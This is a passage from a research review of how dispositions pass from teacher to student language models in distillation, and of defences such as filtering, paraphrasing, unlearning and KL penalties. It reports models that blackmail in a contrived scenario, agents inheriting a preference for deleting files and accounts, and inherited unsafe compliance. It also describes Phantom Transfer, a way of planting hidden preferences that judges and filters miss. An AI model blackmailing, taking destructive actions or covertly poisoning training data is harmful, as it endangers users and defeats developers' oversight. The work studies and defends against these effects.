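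| Student and teacher | Harm avoidance before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original teacher | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite, original teacher | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 65.5% |

After DPO, a significant difference remained for both students, although for Granite it fell from 16.6 points to 7.0. Preference training can still be worthwhile, since the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher was far more harm-avoidant after DPO than the student of the original teacher was without it.

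Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 responses from the same safety dataset had the opposite effect. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students, and compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose to at least 60%. Developers therefore can't assume that every kind of training on safety data will undo what a student has inherited.

Changing some of the distillation data worked better. When the original teacher supplied half of the answers and the harm-accepting teacher supplied the other half, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance was 47.4%, about the same as when the original teacher supplied all of them.

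### Gemini and open models

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a student usually learns from a teacher's answers, may shape much of a commercial model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual examples, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

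The two versions behaved very similarly on most measures. These covered alignment dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task, and behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning therefore seem enough to produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, though the comparison can't separate the effects of those two stages. The team does not extend the claim to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

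The team also found that students often acquire a trait even when examples that mention it are removed. Independent experiments with open models gave the same result, using teachers' answers to 20,000 general prompts and students from different model families.

Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen student trained on its answers also expressed more negative emotion than a student of a Llama teacher, even after a filter removed every example a judge had flagged for negative emotion. The effect was mild, at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

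The tendency to blackmail transferred less reliably. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed someone in nearly every run of a scenario in which its goals conflicted with its employer's. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super did so in 5% of runs before distillation and 26% afterwards. The rate stayed close to zero in two smaller students, but one of them was apparently too weak to handle the scenario coherently, so its low rate is poor evidence about its disposition.

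The third behaviour was denying facts that the Chinese government censors. The Qwen3.5-9B teacher denied 44% of such facts. The Llama 3.2 3B student denied about 1% before distillation and about 35% after, even though a filter had removed the only four China-sensitive examples it found among the 20,000. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another teacher reduced the rate to about 5%.

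### Transfer at different teacher strengths

These experiments show that dispositions can pass through ordinary answers, but not how the amount of transfer depends on the strength of the teacher's disposition. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this by weakening a teacher's refusals in steps. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it from the teacher's activations while the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless questions. The students were fresh copies of the teacher's original model.

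If $T_\alpha$ and $S_\alpha$ are the shares of harmful requests that the teacher and student answer unsafely at steering strength $\alpha$, the transfer ratio is

$$\tau(\alpha) = \frac{S_\alpha - S_0}{T_\alpha - T_0}$$

A ratio of 0 means no transfer and 1 means that the student changed as much as the teacher.

| Steering strength | Llama-2-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
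|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student changed little until the teacher had almost stopped refusing harmful requests, while the Qwen student changed steadily. Some of the later rise in the ratios occurs because a teacher that already answers 94% of harmful requests can hardly score higher, but stronger steering can still change its text and therefore its student.

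Each figure comes from only 100 test requests. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs on that test were incoherent, which makes the last Llama ratio less reliable. König and colleagues did not steer in random directions as a control, so they can't rule out that answers from any disrupted teacher would weaken refusals somewhat.

### Agents that prefer to delete

Agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, can inherit a teacher's preference for certain actions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts. The teacher then wrote plans for tasks that didn't require deletion, and a filter discarded any plan that mentioned a destructive action. They trained students on the remaining plans and tested them on new tasks where both a destructive and a reversible action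 were plausible.

One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained on the original deletion tasks, but with reversible actions instead of destructive ones. The last two columns of the table come from a simulated environment where the agent could investigate before acting and its actions took effect.

| Model | Destructive action first, one-step plan | Destructive action first, simulation | Runs ending in destruction |
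|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that distillation itself made students more likely to begin with a destructive action in the one-step test. Dang and colleagues attribute this to short training plans that taught students to commit to an action immediately. When students could investigate first, both controls stayed close to the original model on that measure, but the deleting teacher's student was still 20 points above the reversible-action control.

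The effect varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the one-step test. It averaged 9 points for a Qwen student of the Llama teacher, but one of the three runs ended below the original Qwen model. Students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything, so the inherited preference mattered mainly when the instructions left the choice open.

### Students that lose their safeguards

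Distillation can also make a student less safe than both its teacher and the student before training. In *Imprinting*, the teacher, the original Qwen3-32B, complied with 4.5% of the HarmBench requests. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the teacher's correct science answers raised the student's compliance from 12.5% to 21.0%, but the other two students' compliance fell slightly.

Even safe answers to harmful requests can weaken a student's safeguards. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. Llama 3 8B's small rise was not statistically significant.

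About a third of the teacher's answers were careful discussions close to harmful subjects rather than simple refusals. Removing these discussions reduced the damage and made two students safer than before distillation. All three students had also become worse at school mathematics, which suggests that the training had erased some of their earlier abilities. The paper also suggests that students amplified the teacher's own weaknesses, but the teacher's 3.1% failure rate is little evidence for that.

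Soft labels can have similar effects. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled safety-trained models on harmless instructions, using a mixture of true answers and teacher probabilities. They varied whether each model received its chat template, the special markers that show who is speaking. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B complied with requests in SORRY-Bench. Before distillation, it complied with 16.0% of them.

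| | Teacher without template | Teacher with template |
|---|---|---|
| Student without template | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Student with template | 18.3% | 51.4% |

The paper identifies the student's template as the main cause, but in these results the loss was large only when both models used their templates. The loss also occurred without a teacher, when fine-tuning Gemma on the same instructions with its template gave 53.2%. But for Llama on HarmBench, distillation with the template raised compliance from 12% to 40%, compared with 23% for fine-tuning alone, so soft labels may sometimes add to the loss.

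Distilled reasoning models show both gains and losses in safety. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared six students of DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes. Four students were 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points worse at recognising risky content, and two were better. All six did worse on questions about discrimination. But when asked risky questions directly, four of the six gave fewer harmful answers than their counterparts.

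In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models refused 32% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. They also produced slightly more toxic text but leaked private information less often, so a single safety score could hide these opposite changes.

One possible cause is that students learn how a safe answer looks without learning when to give one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether a Llama student of DeepSeek-R1 refused depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning, while in GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that distillation is responsible. *DART* (2026) similarly reports that a student learned to reason about differences between demographic groups without acquiring the constraints that kept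 its teacher's outputs safe.

The reasoning in the training data can also cause harmful answers. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on safe DeepSeek-R1 responses still gave them. Removing most kinds of risky reasoning from the data did not help, but also removing wavering ("weak vacillation" in the paper) cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

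A student may also keep unsafe behaviour it had before distillation. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six students on the safety reasoning of seven teachers. A student's internal activations were closer to those of its original model when it gave unsafe answers than when it gave safe ones. Choosing whichever of eight answers had activations least similar to the original model's reduced successful attacks by about 28% to 35% on three tests, but scores on knowledge and mathematics tests also fell by around a tenth.

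### Copying a disposition or generalising from the answers

A student might inherit a disposition from a teacher's task answers in two ways. It might copy patterns that are specific to the teacher and meaningless to a reader, as students seem to do when trained on number lists. Or the answers might show a mild form of the disposition, such as a cautious way of comparing options, which the student then applies to new situations. In the second case, a reader who knew what to look for could in principle find the cause in the text.

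The effect of the training data's format can also be mistaken for either. In a pilot for *Imprinting*, training a teacher to agree or disagree with statements about undesirable traits raised its acceptance of harm from 47% to 74%. A control teacher trained in the same format on unrelated statements reached 65%, so most of the change came from the format. The final experiment largely avoids this because its two opposed teachers trained on the same scenarios in the same format.

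The rewriting results favour generalisation, since a paraphrase keeps an answer's meaning while changing much of its wording. Transfer between different model families, which rarely happens with number lists, also favours it. Neither result is conclusive. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, about 65% of the words from divergence positions were again at divergence positions, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words.

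The behaviour of Dang and colleagues' agents is harder to explain by generalisation. After filtering, the actions in the deleting teacher's plans were less consequential than those in the reversible-action teacher's plans, so a student that generalised from the visible choices should have become more cautious. But the filter also removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, so the selection of remaining tasks may itself have carried information.

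The filter used for the censorship results removed examples about China, but early follow-up work suggests that more general political answers may carry the teacher's habit of denial. If so, the student may have generalised from answers that a broader filter could find.

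## Filtering and rewriting the teacher's data

A developer who wants to keep a teacher's trait out of a student can drop some prompts together with their answers, but this leaves the student with no example of how to behave in those situations. To keep an example for every prompt, the developer can instead replace the suspect answers, either with new attempts by the same teacher or with answers from a different one. The developer can also leave single tokens out of the loss and keep the rest of each answer.

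Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared dropping data with replacing it in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, which the team tested by asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. It also resorts to blackmail in a contrived scenario and expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly says it is wrong.

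### The same prompts with different answers

The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, an open model without these traits, and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers to them. The first set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, came with OLMo's data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on OLMo's. Students of Gemini, Kimi and GLM also tended to score higher on a trait when their teacher did. OLMo itself may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity. That can't explain why the Gemini student trained on OLMo's answers was the least likely to take the opportunity, since it noticed it only slightly less often than the other students did.

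Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, and the choice of teacher made little further difference. The teacher did matter when a Qwen student picked up mild distress from Gemma on prompts from the same OLMo collection, so the Gemini result may depend on the particular student and teachers.

### Dropping prompts and replacing answers

The team then looked for small groups of prompts that controlled each trait. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. They did four training runs for each group.

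| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes |
| Dropped | OLMo's | No |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No |
| Dropped | Gemini's | Yes |

Replacing 5% to 7% of the answers was enough to remove the trait, yet dropping the same prompts had almost no effect.

A weighted average shows how this can happen. Let $k_i$ be the influence of prompt $i$ on the tested behaviour, and let $t_i$ be 1 if Gemini answered it and 0 if the answer came from OLMo's data. Suppose the student's tendency is

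$$s = \frac{\sum_i k_i\,t_i}{\sum_i k_i}$$

and that the chosen 5% of prompts have 80% of the total influence. With Gemini's answers throughout, $s$ is 1. Replacing the chosen answers lowers it to 0.2. Dropping them leaves it at 1, because every remaining answer still comes from Gemini. The student has lost its most relevant examples, but nothing in the data now points the other way.

Date confusion fits this account fairly well. When the team mixed the two sources at random, the confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, and other groups of prompts affected it no more than their size would suggest. Blackmail fits less well. It appeared with a smaller share of Gemini answers than an average would predict, and almost every group tested affected it. It increased when the team used Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where one of the two sources had refused. The team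 suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that many kinds of answer can pass on this tendency.

Conmy (2026), in *open distillation of hereditary traits*, got the same result with open models. Dropping the 844 roleplay prompts from Gemma's 20,000 left Nemotron 3 Super's blackmail rate at 26.2%, compared with 25.8% without a filter. Replacing the answers to those prompts with Qwen3.5-9B's cut the rate to 8.7%, still above Qwen's own rate of 2%. Honest answers to questions about China similarly reduced inherited censorship, after a topic filter had failed.

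### Why a trait survives filtering

The DeepMind team began with seven possible explanations. The table combines two that concern the prompts.

| Explanation | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| The remaining answers contain mild forms of the trait that the filter misses | Still possible |
| The student infers a whole character from the answers, and the trait comes with it | Still possible, with mild support from the random mixtures |
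| The answers carry the trait subliminally | Less likely, according to the team |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and behaves as pretraining text describes Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The prompts fail to show how to behave in the test, or encourage the trait by themselves | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
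| Pretraining fixed the trait | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

Conmy tested the identity explanation in the distress experiment by removing every Gemma answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or a related name. The new student no longer identified as Gemma, but it expressed as much negative emotion as the earlier one.

The team argues against subliminal learning mainly because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initialisations. This argument relies on Cloud and colleagues' original conclusion that the teacher and student must share a base model. Tang and colleagues later found some transfer without a shared initialisation, though it was usually weak. The different initialisations therefore make subliminal learning less likely to be the main cause, but it may still have contributed.

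The training runs are more informative. The student became confused about dates when it trained on Gemini's answers to the date prompts, even when all the other answers came from OLMo's data. It could have learned the trait directly from the content of those answers. But when the team dropped the date prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, the student still acquired the trait from text that mentioned no dates. Mild examples, an inferred character and a subliminal signal could each explain this result.

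The team also points out that students were less confused about dates than their teachers but more prone to blackmail, which simple copying would not predict. This is weak evidence against subliminal learning, because the strength of that effect varies greatly from trait to trait. The result fits better with a student that learns to roleplay and then does so more than its teacher.

### Finding the responsible examples

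If a trait came from a small set of examples, a developer could search for them without knowing what they had in common. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared four ways to do this:

- A language model (the judge) reads each document and scores how strongly it might encourage the behaviour.
- A probe, trained on examples that do and don't show the behaviour, scores the model's activations on each document.
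- An activation method checks whether fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on a document in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- EK-FAC uses gradients to estimate how much each document influenced the behaviour.

The first test of the methods used a problem with a known answer. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 documents from the mix, and a new model was trained on the rest.

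| Method | Share of the bad documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Filtering works well here because the harmful content is explicit and the developer knows what to look for. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) also found that filtering harmful examples by score could substantially reduce this kind of misalignment. Both a simple harmfulness score and attribution methods, which estimate each example's influence on the model, could identify important examples. The influence scores worked best on the model that produced them, so a developer can't fully rely on scores from another model.

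Rosser and Lee then applied their methods to seven ordinary behaviours that OLMo 3 7B shows after fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training documents, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, no method clearly did better than removing documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% didn't reduce how often the model said "your feelings are valid". Stripping the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type either.

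Refusal was the exception, since removing the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced it. Most of the other behaviours appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Refusal didn't, but adding the top-ranked documents to the coding data taught it.

Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, in a middle stage of training that includes instructions and reasoning traces, so fine-tuning on almost any assistant's answers would bring them out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a model that had skipped that stage. Their experiments used a low-compute form of fine-tuning on 1% of the usual data, so the results may differ in a full training run.

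Preference data can pose the same problem. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a method that matches the change in a model's activations during preference training to the difference between the preferred and rejected reply in each training pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied this method to sycophancy. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy, which suggests that it came from small contributions across much of the data.

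### Filtering single tokens

A signal that occupies a few tokens in each of many documents is hard to remove by dropping documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore argue for filtering individual tokens. They either leave the chosen tokens out of the loss or replace them with a placeholder.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested both kinds of filter on number lists from teachers with animal preferences. They used three models and three animals for each. Their best attribution method was EK-FAC, which scores a token or document $z$ by approximating

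$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(q)$$

where $q$ is a set of questions answered with the animal's name, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $H$ describes how the loss curves around the model's weights $\theta$. A high score means that training on $z$ should make the animal's name more likely.

To test the ranking, they trained one student on the top tenth of the data and another on the bottom tenth. If $r$ is how often a model names the animal, the quality of the ranking is

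$$Q = \frac{r_{\text{top}} - r_{\text{bottom}}}{r_{\text{all data}} - r_{\text{untrained}}}$$

A value of 0 means the ranking is useless. When ranking single tokens, EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every case. For one Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the top-ranked tenth of the tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset. When ranking entire lists of numbers, the results depended heavily on the model, and for OLMo-3-7B the method found almost nothing except when the preference was for dogs.

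At the level of single tokens, divergence tokens were usually a better guide than EK-FAC. But to find them, the researchers needed other versions of the teacher with different preferences. A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for may be unable to make suitable versions. There may be simpler remedies for number lists. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the transfer.

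Token filters also have trouble with broad traits. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to a model's training data and found that token filtering was less reliable than its other interventions when a trait was spread widely through the text. Any text filter also has limited use against a teacher's probabilities. In Askin and colleagues' on-policy experiment, removing misaligned answers did not weaken the transfer.

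### Paraphrases by a biased model

Rewriting an answer should disrupt any signal that depends on its wording, but the rewriting model can add a signal of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words associated with the animal. The researchers then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

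The students' preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of controls trained on paraphrases from the same model without the instruction. Their preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The gains for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

Students picked up the teacher's preference for an animal even from text that criticized it. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing", the students' preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points, and the gain for eagles was 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same sentences by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so frequent mention of the animal wasn't the cause. Fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases softened or reversed the criticism. These tests used one model as both teacher and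 student and measured only a harmless preference.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues report a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B, a preference for tigers and a stricter filter. Their work builds on that of Bozoukov and colleagues, who had a biased teacher paraphrase an existing set of instructions and answers. Blank and colleagues found that a single vector in the model's activations accounted for the transfer, as it had with number lists.

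Paraphrasing the teacher's data protects the student from a trait only if the paraphraser lacks that trait. Even then, the rewriting tests in *Imprinting* showed that the protection may be incomplete.

### Phantom Transfer

Both problems matter more if someone plants a trait on purpose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could stop a hidden preference from spreading through short answers to ordinary instructions. The teacher favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and the researchers removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. Students still acquired it, including those from other model families. For example, after training on Gemma 3's answers, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers to questions about its favourite figure, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 74%. Control students never named Reagan.

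Draganov and colleagues then applied further defences. No judge or word-frequency filter flagged more than 6% of the data, even when it had a full description of the method. The figure is low partly because the researchers had already used a similar judge to clean the data. The table shows how often two students named the favoured subject, averaged over the four subjects. Each underlying rate comes from about 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

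| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a random 10% of the data | 56.8% | 59.8% |
| Judge that knows the method and the subject | 52.0% | 50.3% |
| Paraphrasing every answer with another model | 39.0% | 32.5% |

The paper calls the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing cut the average by about a third for GPT-4.1 and nearly half for GPT-4.1 mini. However, GPT-4.1 mini's rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52% with paraphrasing.

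The same kinds of filter worked against overt attacks. Both the judge and the word-frequency filter caught every example with a conspicuous trigger word and every example designed to give a model Hitler's persona. In a subtler dataset about Israeli dishes, only the fully informed judge found the examples.

The cause of the transfer is uncertain. Answers to open-ended prompts passed on the preference much more strongly than answers to narrower ones, which suggests that the teacher expressed it through small choices of wording and emphasis. The judge's few successes also suggest this. For example, it flagged an answer in the British dataset that recommended "bin liners" for a party, which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". Conmy likewise questions whether the filters catch indirect associations, such as the one between London and rain. If such associations carry the preference,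 a better filter might find more of them. But when the researchers steered a teacher's activations towards the preference, its answers expressed the preference openly and still passed on less of it, which this explanation doesn't account for.

The share of affected data mattered more than the amount. A dataset with 2,000 affected answers and 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as one with 4,000 affected and 6,000 clean. Adding clean answers should therefore weaken a hidden preference even when the developer can't find the affected answers.

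### The cost in data and skill

Stricter filters discard more data for little extra benefit. In Conmy's distress experiment, one pass of a judge removed 1,011 of 20,000 answers, and the student's average score was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10. Removing every answer flagged in any of several passes discarded 1,988 answers and lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the additional answers removed were borderline cases.

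Heavy filtering can also damage the student, which a developer who measures only the unwanted trait could mistake for success. Rosser and Lee removed increasing shares of the data to reduce OLMo's habit of presenting both sides, and the habit declined at the same rate whether the documents were selected by a judge or at random. Filtering with one probe seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks, but that student had barely learned to act as an assistant, and its scores on every other behaviour were also close to those of the model before fine-tuning.

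Replacing answers keeps the number of examples the same, but the student then learns from the replacement teacher, weaknesses and traits included. New training data can also reduce other abilities. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found such losses in models trained to follow a written specification of good behaviour, and found that mixing in harmless answers from the model itself reduced them. It also found that later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact, so developers who have corrected a trait may need to test for it again after each further stage of training.

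The developer also has to know which answers to replace. Date prompts are an obvious place to look for date confusion, but Conmy notes that the link between roleplay and blackmail was not obvious in advance. Testing each guess means training another student, and in Rosser and Lee's project retraining took more time and money than all the methods for scoring documents.

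## Changing the student or the training procedure

Filtering and replacing answers work best when a developer already suspects which answers carry a trait. A developer can also leave the data unchanged and start the student from different weights, add a penalty to its loss, or edit the student after training. PATE changes the procedure by adding noise to the teachers' votes, but this doesn't block a trait that most of the teachers share.

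### A student from another model family

The simplest change is to pick a student unrelated to the teacher. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested how well this works for number lists. Teachers from three model families each wrote 40,000 lists while instructed to love owls, and 40,000 more while instructed to be malicious. Each student then trained on the 10,000 lists judged most likely to pass on the trait, which were those whose probability under the student rose most when a trait prompt was added. The table shows how often the students chose owls or gave malicious answers.

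| Student | Owls, same-model teacher | Owls, other teachers | Malicious, same-model teacher | Malicious, other teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 1.0–2.1% | 45.2% | 0.0–0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 0.8–1.0% | 0.8% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.3% | 1.5–2.1% | 8.2% | 0.2–0.4% |

Qwen and Llama chose owls about 1% of the time before training, and almost nothing passed to them from unrelated teachers. But using an unrelated teacher doesn't prevent transfer through every kind of training signal. Acceptance of harm passed between model families through correct answers to science questions, and a preference for bears passed between them through soft labels.

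### Fresh weights after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove a skill from a finished model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Often it only suppresses the skill, and a short round of fine-tuning restores it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the skill is much harder to restore if the developer distils the unlearned model into a new network that starts with random weights.

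They trained their own small models so that they knew exactly what each had learned. A 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean from a billion tokens each, and the aim was to remove Korean. A 300-million-parameter model learned arithmetic, and the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For comparison, they also trained an "oracle" of each kind that never saw the unwanted material. The procedure had three steps:

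1. Suppress the skill, using labelled examples that amount to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.
2. Train a random network of the same design to match the suppressed model's probabilities on the original pretraining mixture, including the Korean text or the multiplication problems.
3. Attack the student by fine-tuning it on the unwanted material for 500 steps. Repeat this at ten learning rates and report whichever recovers the most.

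The best suppression method pushed the model towards giving every token equal probability on unwanted material. In arithmetic, it cut accuracy from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction. Under attack, the suppressed models quickly relearned the unwanted material. Their distilled students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Another suppression method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 7% on the unwanted ones, and its student resisted the attack less well.

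A further experiment shows why the starting weights matter. Lee and colleagues trained both the original model and a random network to match the probabilities of the oracle, a model that had never learned Korean, until the KL divergence was close to zero. Both then behaved almost exactly like the oracle, but the original model relearned Korean quickly, while the random network took about as long as the oracle. The distillation loss depends only on outputs, so the original model could satisfy it by masking its Korean ability and keeping most of the weights behind it. The random network had no such weights, and the oracle's outputs gave it no information about how to build them.

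This is compatible with Behrens and Zdeborová's finding that students recovered memorised labels for records they had never seen. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) likewise reports that students picked up knowledge of domains absent from their training data, though they tended to lose it when they later learned from other teachers. The knowledge had not been suppressed in either study's teachers, so it still affected their probabilities on other inputs. Lee and colleagues' teachers had learned to give uninformative probabilities on the unwanted material itself. Fresh weights therefore help only if the suppression covers the teacher's outputs on all the distillation data. Lee and colleagues' experiments also concerned skills, not traits, and a trait such as a preference for an animal can alter outputs on almost any text.

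A student also copies whatever damage the suppression does to the teacher. *DUET* (2026) distilled from a teacher that had unlearned too aggressively and lost much of its general ability. The student lost general knowledge too and didn't unlearn the target material well.

### Partly noised students

Starting from random weights costs about as much as pretraining, since Lee and colleagues gave these students as many training steps as the original models. Their cheaper method, UNDO, damages the suppressed model and then repairs it:

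$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The student then learns from the undamaged suppressed model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skills, or has been through the pretraining data once. With a higher $\alpha$, relearning was slower and repair took more compute. The noise mattered less, and shrinking the weights without adding any could also work.

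At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. These percentages are based on the number of training steps, so they leave out the compute needed to run the teacher at each step. But perfect filtering would require labeling the entire pretraining dataset.

The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They had the resources to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining. With $\alpha = 0.25$, relearning slowed, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value used in the main comparisons on small models, accuracy fell to 25%, which is no better than guessing. Overall, UNDO balanced safety and ability about as well as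 other methods designed to resist relearning. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair stage. That is plausible, because the small models needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining data to recover at $\alpha = 0.6$, but nobody has yet shown that a longer repair would work for Gemma.

### Penalising change from the base model

Unlike UNDO, a KL penalty that keeps the student close to its base model doesn't require the developer to name the skill to remove, because it discourages every change. It therefore discourages useful learning too. One way to manage this is liminal training, which fades the penalty out after the first pass through the data.

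Yanagisawa and colleagues compared several schedules on a visible trait. GPT-4.1 nano solved school mathematics problems in French, and the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the solutions. The researchers asked the student questions in English. The table shows how often it replied in French, averaged over training, and its accuracy on mathematics problems.

| When the penalty applied | Replies in French | Accuracy |
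|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then fading (liminal training) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

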